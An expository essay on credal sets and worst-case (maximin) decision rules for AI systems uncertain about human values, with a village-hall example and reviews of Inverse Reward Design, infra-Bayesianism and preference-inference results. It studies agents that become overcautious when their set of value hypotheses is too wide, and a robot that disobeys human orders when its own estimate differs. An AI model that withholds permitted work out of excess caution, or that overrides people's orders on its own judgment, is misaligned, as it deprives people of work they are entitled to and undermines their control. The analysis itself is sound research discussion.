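# How wide a credal set over human values should be, and the overcaution that follows when it is too wide

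## Credal sets over human values and the worst-case rule

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents the beliefs of an agent with no good grounds for settling on just one. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have mostly used credal sets for uncertain facts, such as the contents of an urn, but an agent can also use them for uncertain values. A planner or an AI system often has to act for people without knowing exactly what they want. One cautious policy is to pick the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. How well this policy works depends heavily on the set's width, which is how much its distributions can differ.

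### Value hypotheses

A value hypothesis is one possible account of what people want, expressed as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. Researchers in AI safety often study uncertainty about values through assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a utility function that only the human knows. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analysed a version in which the machine can act at once, defer to the human or do nothing. They proved that the machine always stays under supervision if the human is fully rational. If the human's reasoning has limits, as everybody's does, the machine stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility function instead of relying on a single best estimate. The result leaves open what form that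 model should take.

Suppose an agent looks after a run-down village hall and can overhaul it, repair it or leave it alone. It has three hypotheses about the villagers. Under H1, they want a comfortable modern building. Under H2, they want that too, but they mind the cost and the upheaval. Under H3, they treasure the old interior, which is irreplaceable. The table gives the value of each option relative to leaving the hall alone.

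| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 | Best guess (half H1, half H2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 10 | 6 | -90 | 8 |
| Repair | 4 | 5 | -1 | 4.5 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest approach is to give each hypothesis a probability and maximise expected value. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same kind of inputs, with ethical theories in place of the villagers' wishes. Each theory scores every action in every situation, and the agent has a fixed credence in each theory. In the village, the agent's best guess gives H1 and H2 a probability of one half each, so it overhauls the hall for an expected value of 8. The -90 under H3 doesn't affect this figure because H3 has probability zero.

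### When no single probability is justified

The trouble with this approach is finding the probabilities. Halpern's *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (2018) argues that a probability is "not good at representing ignorance". If a coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, one half is a sensible probability for heads. If nobody has ever tossed it and its bias is unknown, symmetry also suggests one half, so the number doesn't distinguish two very different states of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how a set of probabilities can distinguish them. The first coin gets the single value 0.5, and the second gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Ignorance like that about the second coin is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk with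 known odds.

Many people also choose as if the difference mattered. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but prefer to bet on urn A whichever colour they need to draw. No single probability fits this pattern. Preferring urn A for black implies that black from urn B has a probability below one half, and preferring it for red implies the same for red, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the subject has too little information to form one prior, so considers several and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility.

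This is fairly weak evidence about how an agent *ought* to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose. It also cites a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think subjects are applying habits that make sense when somebody may have rigged the odds. Defenders of single probabilities also reply that the difference between the coins shows up in how the agent would learn. A credence based on a hundred tosses barely changes after one more, while a credence based on symmetry changes a lot. The encyclopedia points out that this still gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin.

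The case for sets seems stronger for values than for urns. An agent cannot count how often H3 has been true of villages like this one, at least not in the way it can count heads. Assigning equal probabilities isn't a neutral fallback, because the result depends on how the agent lists the possibilities. With three hypotheses, H3 gets one third. If the agent splits H3 into a version about the panelling and a version about the stage, attachment to the old interior gets one half, although nobody has learned anything about the villagers. A set lets the agent avoid making up a single number, but somebody still has to judge how wide the set should be.

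### The maximin rule

With n value hypotheses u₁, …, uₙ, a probability distribution is a list p = (p₁, …, pₙ) of non-negative numbers that add up to one. All such lists together form a simplex. For three hypotheses the simplex is a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty in one hypothesis. A credal set C is a nonempty part of the simplex that is closed, so that it includes its own boundary, and convex, so that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use the same definition for distributions over observable outcomes, and they credit the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The worst-case value of an option a is

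V(a) = min over p in C of Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(a),

where uᵢ(a) is the expected value of the option if hypothesis i is right. Because C is closed, some member of it actually attains the minimum. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the highest V(a).

If C contains a single distribution, V(a) is ordinary expected utility, because there is nothing to minimise over. If C is the full simplex, V(a) is the lowest number in the option's row of the table. A weighted average cannot fall below the lowest number being averaged, and the simplex contains the distribution that puts all its weight on that number. The full simplex gives -90 for the overhaul, -1 for the repair and 0 for leaving the hall alone, so the agent leaves it alone. *Great Expectations. Part II* accordingly describes the rule as a sort of hybrid of expected utility and plain maximin.

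Between these extremes, what the agent knows about the probabilities can change the choice. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shopper, Hannah, who wavers between two jackets. In one frame of mind she values jacket A at 0.9, and in the other at 0.4. She values jacket B at 0.5 in both. If her past shopping shows that the first frame of mind has a probability of at least one half, the worst case for A is 0.65 and A wins. With no information about the probability, the worst case for A falls to 0.4 and B wins. The calculation is the same for the agent in the village, although Hannah's preferences really do vary from moment to moment, while the agent is ignorant of preferences that may be quite stable.

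Why judge an option by its worst case at all? Gilboa and Schmeidler's answer is a theorem. They list conditions on a person's preferences between gambles and prove that the conditions hold exactly when the person ranks gambles by minimum expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Most of the conditions are standard, such as transitivity and continuity. Two carry the weight:

- *Certainty-independence*: mixing two gambles with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
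- *Uncertainty aversion*: a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one.

Urn B shows the appeal of the second. A bet on either colour may have terrible odds, but someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between black and red wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

In this theorem the utility function is fixed and the set ranges over probabilities for states of the world. Maccheroni's *Maxmin under risk* (2002) proves a counterpart for values, in which the probabilities are known but the person's evaluation of the outcomes is unclear. She acts as if she computed several expected utilities and took the lowest.

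These theorems show which attitudes go with the rule, but not that every rational agent must have them, and a critic can accept credal sets and reject the pessimism. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses a worst-case method itself, concedes that imprecise probabilities do not by themselves justify pessimism in the face of ignorance. Levi himself favoured a far more permissive criterion, E-admissibility, which *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) defines as choosing any option that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. With the full simplex over the villagers' values, E-admissibility allows all three options: the overhaul is best under H1, leaving the hall alone is best under H3, and the repair is best under a mixture of 90% H1 and 10% H3, where it is worth 3.5 and the other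 two are worth 0. An agent using E-admissibility still needs some way to choose among them, whereas the maximin rule does choose but makes the agent more cautious.

### From a set of distributions to a set of utility functions

Maccheroni's rule takes the worst of a set of utility functions, and the agent in the village takes the worst of a set of probability distributions over utility functions. When the agent's model of the world is fixed, these come to the same thing. Let q(o) be the probability the model gives to outcome o if the agent chooses a certain option. The expected value of that option under a distribution p is

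Σᵢ pᵢ Σₒ q(o) uᵢ(o) = Σₒ q(o) [Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(o)].

The right-hand side only changes the order of the sums. The expression in square brackets is a number for each outcome, so it is a utility function in its own right, a blend of the hypotheses in the proportions p. Half H1 and half H2, for instance, is equivalent to one villager who values the three options at 8, 4.5 and 0. Every distribution in C gives one such blend, and because C is convex the blends form a convex set of utility functions. (Blending also presupposes that the hypotheses measure value in a common unit.)

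The equivalence can fail if the agent is also unsure about the facts, and the facts bear on the values. For example, heavy use of the hall might be a sign that the villagers love it as it is. The right blend then depends on the state of the world, so the agent needs joint distributions over facts and values.

Under the maximin rule, requiring the credal set to be convex makes no difference, even for an agent who thinks H1, H2 and H3 are each possible but sees no reason to add every mixture of them. For a given option, expected value is linear in p, so if two distributions give the option values v and w, a mixture with weight λ on the first gives λv + (1 − λ)w, which is never below the smaller of v and w. Adding mixtures therefore cannot lower the minimum, and it cannot raise the minimum because the original distributions are still in the set. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull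 of the original list. If the list consists of certainty in H1, certainty in H2 and certainty in H3, its hull is the whole triangle, and both give worst cases of -90, -1 and 0.

An agent whose set has finitely many corners saves computation because it needs to check only those. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same fact in its software, which stores only the extreme points of a somewhat more general kind of set. The argument depends on the maximin rule, however. Under E-admissibility the hull matters. The repair is never the best option if the list contains only the three certainties, but it becomes admissible once the mixtures are added.

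### Infra-Bayesianism and the known reward

Much of the recent interest in this rule within AI safety comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of exact hypotheses about its environment, and its best guarantees assume that one of them is true. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy objected that the real world is too complicated for any agent's list to include an exact description of it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a partial description, expressed as a convex set of distributions. In one of Kosoy's examples, the environment produces an endless string of bits. A hypothesis can fix every second bit at zero and leave the rest unspecified, even if they follow a pattern that no computer could predict. The corresponding set contains every distribution in which every second bit is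 zero.

The agent can hold many such hypotheses and put ordinary probabilities on them. In Aryal and colleagues' implementation, the agent averages where it has meaningful weights and takes the worst case where it has none. For some classes of hypotheses, an agent can provably learn to do nearly as well as the true hypothesis guarantees.

All of this concerns uncertainty about the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) assumes a known reward function, which computes the agent's reward from its action and what it then observes. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot can predict objects well and people badly, so it uses a set of distributions for people's behaviour, but what counts as success is given. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, the learner likewise knows the reward function but not the true hypothesis.

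The forum discussion *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning* opens with the obvious proposal for closing this gap, which is to treat the unknown human utility function as part of the environment and take the worst case over it too. But while an agent with a known reward function can work out from the outcome how well it did, the agent in the village can look at a freshly overhauled hall and still not know whether it has scored 10 or -90. So the worst-case rule carries over to values directly, but the learning results need further argument.

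### Two ways to get the width wrong

A set that is too narrow may contain neither the true values nor anything close enough to them, which is called misspecification. If the agent considers only mixtures of H1 and H2, the worst cases are 6 for the overhaul, 4 for the repair and 0 for leaving the hall alone, so it overhauls the hall. If H3 is true, the villagers lose 90.

A set that is too wide leads to overcaution, which is the value lost by guarding against hypotheses that are false or very unlikely. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) identifies as a primary concern that decisions based on the worst utility function in a set can become too conservative when the set is large. With the full triangle, the agent leaves the hall alone, and if H1 is true, the villagers miss an improvement worth 10.

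## What goes wrong when the set is too narrow

An agent that leaves H3 out of its credal set can follow the maximin rule exactly and still do great harm. The overhaul's worst case is 6 only across the hypotheses in the set, and under H3 the villagers lose 90.

The set doesn't have to contain the true values exactly. Let u* be the villagers' true utility function, and suppose some distribution in C gives a blend that values option a within ε of u*(a). The blend values a at V(a) or more, because V(a) is the minimum over the whole set, so the true value is at least V(a) − ε. If the villagers resemble H2 but mind the upheaval slightly more, the overhaul might be worth 5, which is 1 below the guaranteed value. Under H3 the nearest blend is off by 96, so the true value is only guaranteed to be at least −90.

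### More data can make it worse

Suppose the agent asks villagers one at a time whether they would like modern lighting in the hall. Under H1, 80% would say yes, under H2 60%, and under H3 30%. H3 is true, but it started with probability zero, so no answer can raise it. Six of the first twenty villagers say yes. Each yes multiplies the odds of H2 against H1 by 0.75 and each no doubles them, so the twenty answers together multiply the odds by about 2,900. An agent that started with even odds is now more than 99.9% sure of H2. A credal set doesn't help. If its members gave H2 anything from 10% to 90% at the start, they all now give it more than 99.6%. The set has shrunk almost to a point, which looks like successful learning, but the agent still overhauls the hall because that is the best option under H2 as well.

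This happens quite generally. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that, for a finite list of candidates, probability concentrates on the candidate closest to the true distribution, even if none of them is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger classes of candidates. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a candidate predicts the data but is a poor guide to how much harm its errors can do. H2 predicts answers about lighting better than H1 does, but both are badly wrong about the overhaul.

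The agent also can't rely on a stated level of confidence. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that when the model is misspecified, a Bayesian region may contain the true quantity far less often than its nominal probability implies. Giving the true hypothesis a small positive probability isn't always enough either, because the damage can come before the evidence. In simulations by Aryal and colleagues, a Bayesian agent that gave a common danger a probability of 1% met catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for an infra-Bayesian agent.

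The villagers' answers do contain a warning, because six or fewer yeses out of twenty would have a probability below 1% if H2 were true. An agent that only compares H1 with H2 never notices this, but a separate test of fit would reveal it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) built such a test for a simulated robot that uses a human's orders to estimate how much weight the human gives to various features of its actions, and disobeys when its estimate favors a different action. The robot adopts whichever weights make the orders most probable. Almost any single order is the best action under some set of weights, so an estimate based on one order should nearly always agree with that order. If it often disagrees, the robot is probably missing a feature that the human cares about. The robot obeyed its first ten orders while it ran this check, and kept obeying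 if the check indicated a missing feature. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

In the same simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features still reached the greatest possible advantage over plain obedience, while a robot with missing features could do worse than obeying. Milli and colleagues concluded that it is far better to include too many features than too few. This is a decent argument for wide sets, but it doesn't apply directly to the maximin rule. Their robot acts on a single best estimate, so data can drive the weight on an irrelevant feature towards zero. Under maximin, an extra hypothesis can change the choice for as long as it stays in the set.

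### How small an error is enough

The bound V(a) − ε only requires the set to be accurate about the option the agent picks. But an agent that searches hard for good options tends to find ones its hypotheses overrate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, worked out how little error this takes. In their model, developers accept a machine if its value function is close enough to the human one, and the machine then optimises the world with ever greater power. They call a value function catastrophic if this optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method.

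In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, a machine can assign the wrong value to just one state and, as a result, rank the worst state highest. The proof copies the human value function and changes only the worst state's value, raising it to the maximum. In the paper's railway example, a machine controls two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains crash. The machine assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1.

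If people's values take at least three levels, tolerance for error grows when people would be perfectly happy with several states, because a catastrophic function must then be wrong about all of those states and one more. This tolerance disappears in a continuous world, where a catastrophic function can match human values everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin spike around the worst point. Cross and colleagues also considered machines whose objectives include everything people care about but trade those things off differently. A restaurant's AI system might have an objective that includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. How bad this can get depends on how people would rate the worst outcome among those where nothing they care about can improve without something else they care about getting worse.

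These theorems prove that catastrophic value functions exist, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Still, an omission like H3 is plausible, because people get attached to old buildings.

The theorems concern a single value function. A credal set offers some extra protection, because its worst-case value for an option can be badly overstated only if every member overrates that option. One accurate hypothesis would lower the minimum. Several hypotheses with different errors can therefore compensate for one another, but H1 and H2 can't because they share the same error.

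### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as the definition of it. This could help an agent discover blind spots in its instructions. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths and to keep off the grass. Because she never thinks about lava, the robot may drive straight through it if it takes her reward function literally.

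In their model, the features φ of a path record such things as how much of each terrain it crosses, and the reward of the path is a weighted sum w·φ. The true weights are w, and Alice writes down proxy weights v. Let φ̄(v) be the average features of the robot's paths when it optimises v in the training environment. The key assumption is that Alice tends to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour there:

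P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̄(v)),

where a higher β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution over the true weights. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. One of their methods sampled a limited number of alternative proxies. The other treated v as if Alice had demonstrated good behaviour β times.

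The training map contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̄(v) is zero for every proxy, and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's choice of v, and its uncertainty about lava stays as wide as in the prior. The posterior narrows for dirt and grass, which do appear in training. This seems to me the most attractive part of the proposal.

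Maximising expected reward would ignore the remaining uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with the average weights. The robot instead draws a sample of weights from the posterior and looks for the path whose lowest reward over the sample is highest. This is the maximin rule applied to the convex hull of the sample. A stricter version, which takes the minimum separately at each step of the path, was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that it compensated for small samples, because a sampled w then needs to give a low reward to only one terrain rather than to all of them at once.

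Inverse Reward Design tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world in which lava covers 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps, and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. In the first test the robot could detect lava, but Alice had never had a reason to consider lava's weight in the reward. In the second, two sensors agreed throughout training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. In both tests the robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the proxy reward literally. Two harder tests removed the lava detector and gave the robot 50 noisy numbers for each cell. When Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the method did about as well as before. When she first trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely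 to label at least one lava cell as a target. The paper's method did worse because it reasoned from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the numbers, so it was harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour.

The worst case also needs a reference point. Suppose we compare two actions and shift the features so that those of the second are all zero. The second action is then worth zero under every w, and the robot chooses it unless the first is better under every w in the sample. Setting the first action's features to zero instead favours the first action, although the actions themselves haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried giving the value zero to the starting state, to the average features from training, and to a kind of average over all possible paths. The training average worked best. They attributed this to the similarity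 between the training and test maps, and expected the right choice to depend on the situation, as it does for baselines in general.

The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. A small experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a penalty for uncertainty can reverse an agent's choice. The agent knows the reward of every tile except one. Judged by average reward, the route across the unknown tile is worth 8.0 and the way round 5.2. After a penalty of two standard deviations for uncertainty, the route across is worth only 2.7, so the agent goes round, whatever is on the tile. One remedy is for the agent to ask the designer to compare reward functions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Active Inverse Reward Design*,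 and it substantially outperformed the original method in test environments.

Inverse Reward Design repairs Alice's omission only because the robot's prior already includes reward functions that penalise lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't work well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what Alice wants. The method can keep H3 in a set that would otherwise have narrowed too far, but only if the prior already includes H3.

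### Why behaviour alone cannot narrow the set

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an agent that starts with every conceivable value hypothesis cannot eliminate any of them using people's behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from R, such as one that produces it whatever the reward.

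Suppose the villagers have never altered their hall. They may choose sensibly and treasure it, as in H3, or they may be people who would love a modern building, as in H1, but always put things off. Both accounts fit the record perfectly. Asking the villagers doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are behaviour too.

This ignorance can make an agent perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved for machines whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. In the version for human behaviour, the agent already knows the person's complete behaviour and how the environment works, but every planner and every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. Under these assumptions,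 whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function compatible with the evidence is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse, which fits the evidence equally well. Under the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, the best is worth M, the worst is worth m, and the agent's policy is worth some G in between. The agent's regret is M − G if this reward function is true and G − m if its reverse is true. The two add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. In the village, an agent that considers only H3 and its exact reverse risks a regret of 90 whether it overhauls the hall or leaves it alone. Tossing a coin between the two has a regret of 45 whichever is true, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

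Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, because the simplest ones are absurd. In one, the villagers want nothing and just behave as they do. In another, they want to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeed perfectly. Any sensible account has to be longer, because it must specify which biases people have and how strong each one is. Simplicity can't even distinguish a sensible account from one in which people have the opposite values and act against them, since adding two minus signs takes almost no extra description. The claim that sensible accounts are more complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. The claim about opposite values assumes only a reasonable choice of language for measuring complexity, and seems to me harder to dispute.

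So an agent can narrow its set only by assuming something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people rely on shared ones whenever they judge each other's motives. Machine learning researchers usually assume noisy rationality, which means that people can choose any option, but the probability of choosing it rises exponentially with its value. Inverse Reward Design assumes this about Alice. If the agent assumes it about the villagers, decades of leaving the hall alone are strong evidence for H3. If the villagers are in fact procrastinators who want a modern building, the same assumption removes their true values from the set.

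The agent may get no warning when this happens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't choose as the model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be their real one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a milder case, in which experts' behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, for example because they are somewhat noisier than the learner assumes. With enough data, the learned reward then carries over to new settings about as well as the expert does. A systematic bias such as procrastination is more worrying because it can make the behaviour fit a quite different reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests learning how behaviour relates to reward from tasks where people's rewards are known. This should help as long as people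 choose in much the same way on the tasks that matter.

Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy proposes scoring each candidate utility function by how well the person's behaviour maximises it, with a penalty for complexity. A utility function that rewards whatever the person does will typically score badly, because describing it takes about as much information as describing the behaviour. Its negative also scores badly, because people would be terrible at maximising it. Kosoy expects the method to give stable answers for strongly goal-directed agents, but not for something like a rock.

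The mathematics is unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that if the same behaviour is ideal for two utility functions, they must be equivalent in a certain local sense. According to a later note on the post, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Kosoy also points out that perfect inference is probably possible only in the limit of a perfectly effective agent, which no human is. The scoring rule also relies on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call that a normative assumption, in which case the dispute is largely about whether such a modest assumption is enough.

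## How one pessimistic hypothesis takes over a wide set

An agent overhauls the hall if it considers only mixtures of H1 and H2, but leaves it alone if it considers the full triangle. A natural compromise, called the ε-contamination model, keeps the best guess but gives a share of the weight to some other distribution. Peter Huber proposed the model for robust statistics in 1964, and *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) describes it as a useful special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets of priors.

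Let p̂ be the best guess, which gives H1 and H2 a probability of one half each, and let e be the share. The credal set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − e)p̂ + eq,

where q can be any distribution over the hypotheses. The share e is the set's width. If e is 0, the set contains only the best guess, and if e is 1, it is the full triangle.

### How little weight it takes

The best guess contributes a fixed amount to an option's expected value. The rest is an average of the numbers in the option's row of the table, weighted by q, and it is lowest when q puts everything on the lowest number. So the whole share goes to a single hypothesis, the binding hypothesis. For both the overhaul and the repair this is H3, and the worst-case values are

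- overhaul: 8(1 − e) − 90e = 8 − 98e
- repair: 4.5(1 − e) − e = 4.5 − 5.5e
- leaving the hall alone: 0.

The agent overhauls the hall if the share e is below 3.5/92.5, or about 3.8%, because the overhaul then ranks above the repair. It repairs the hall if e is between 3.8% and 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, where the repair's value falls to zero, and it does nothing if e is higher.

A small weight on H3 is therefore enough to rule out the overhaul, even though the best guess gives H3 none. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares the maximin rule to a game against nature, in which an opponent picks the distribution in the set that hurts the agent most. A designer who sets e at 5% may only mean that the best guess could be wrong in some way. If that 5% were spread evenly over a hundred possible mistakes, H3 would get 0.05% and lower the value of the overhaul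 by about 0.05. But the opponent gives H3 the full 5%, which lowers the value by 4.9.

The threshold also depends on how large a loss H3 assigns to the overhaul. With a loss of 900 instead of 90, the agent would drop the overhaul at a share of about 0.4%, and with a loss of 9,000, at about 0.04%. Nobody has measured these losses, and it's hard to see how the agent could tell a loss of 900 from one of 9,000 when it has never met a villager who holds H3.

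In this example the maximin agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian who gives H3 a probability of exactly e. If H3 really deserves 5%, the repair also has the higher expected value, so choosing it isn't overcautious. But if H3 deserves only 1%, the overhaul is worth about 7.0 and the repair about 4.4, so an agent with e set at 5% loses about 2.6 in expected value by choosing the repair. *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the maximin agent to Paranoid Perry, a Bayesian whose strange prior makes him avoid ambiguous bets, and argues that the maximin rule is bad for the same reason that Perry seems irrational.

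The classic version of this complaint is about plain maximin, which ignores probabilities. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight and the plane might crash, so maximin recommends the tedious job, however small the risk. The same reasoning rules out crossing a street. Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to make one's behaviour "wholly dependent on some highly unlikely unfavorable contingencies".

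A contamination set is less extreme, because the New Yorker can still fly if the contamination share is small enough, though it may have to be very small. If the better job is worth 10 and death is worth −1,000,000, the share must be below about 0.001%. At 1%, the advice is the same as under plain maximin.

Critics have also said that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that this criticism does not apply if there are no probabilities to be averse to. He concedes that it has some force if the probability of disaster is known to lie in a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. A credal set can express such a range. If the agent could cap the probability of H3 at 0.05%, the worst case for the overhaul would be 7.95 and the agent would go ahead.

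### A wider set can make the agent bolder

Suppose somebody suggests a fourth hypothesis. Under H4, the hall is a memorial and the villagers would regard any building work as desecration. The overhaul and the repair are both worth −100, and leaving the hall alone is still worth 0. The best guess gives H4 no weight, but q can now put weight on it. H4 becomes the binding hypothesis for both interventions:

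- overhaul: 8(1 − e) − 100e = 8 − 108e
- repair: 4.5(1 − e) − 100e = 4.5 − 104.5e.

The overhaul is now better than the repair at every share below 100%, so the agent never repairs the hall. It chooses the overhaul when e is below 8/108, or about 7.4%, and does nothing when e is higher.

| Share e | Overhaul / repair, H1–H3 | Choice | Overhaul / repair, H1–H4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 / 4.5 | Overhaul | 8.0 / 4.5 | Overhaul |
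| 2% | 6.0 / 4.4 | Overhaul | 5.8 / 2.4 | Overhaul |
| 5% | 3.1 / 4.2 | Repair | 2.6 / −0.7 | Overhaul |
| 10% | −1.8 / 4.0 | Repair | −2.8 / −6.0 | Leave alone |

The new hypothesis makes the agent more cautious at 10%, as one would expect, but less cautious at 5%. Adding H4 makes the set strictly wider, since every earlier distribution stays in it, yet at 5% the agent switches from the repair to the overhaul. If H3 is true, the villagers then lose 90 instead of 1.

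Widening a set can never raise an option's worst-case value, but the agent chooses by comparing options, and adding H4 lowers the repair's worst-case value far more than the overhaul's. The repair's advantage was that it does little harm under H3. Both options are equally terrible under H4, so once the agent judges them by H4, that advantage no longer counts and the agent can choose between them only by its best guess.

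This can't happen if the list of hypotheses stays the same and only e grows. Each option's worst-case value is then a straight line from its best-guess value at e = 0 to its lowest value at e = 1. As e rises, the highest line can only be overtaken by one that ends higher, so the agent only moves to options with a better worst case. Adding a hypothesis, however, can change where the lines end. A designer is therefore mistaken to believe that adding every frightening possibility to the list can only make the agent safer.

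### The cost of caution in an experiment

Aryal and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the simulation where a Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each run takes place in either a safe world or a risky one. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The other arm is harmless in both worlds.

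The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but none for whether the world is risky, so on that question its set is as wide as possible. Aryal and colleagues measured regret as how much less expected reward an agent gets than a policy that knows the true world.

| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
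|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, accurate prior | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, accurate prior | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |

In a safe world, the better arm yields 0.4 more reward per pull on average. A regret of 39.6 is therefore equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, and the 95th percentile of 40.0 is equivalent to 100, which was probably the length of a run. The infra-Bayesian agent thus typically tried the better arm about once, which gave it almost no chance to find out that the arm was safe.

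When most worlds are safe, median regret makes the Bayesian agent look better than it is, because the median doesn't reflect its rare disasters. But risky worlds make up only 1% of the total, so even if the Bayesian agent had a regret of 960 in every one of them, they would add only about 10 to its average, and the infra-Bayesian agent would still do several times worse.

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did better than the Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it. This barely helped when the prior was wrong, with a median regret of 595.2 and a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. They didn't test a Bayesian that wrongly expects danger in a safe world. It would presumably also avoid the better arm and lose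 about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent did.

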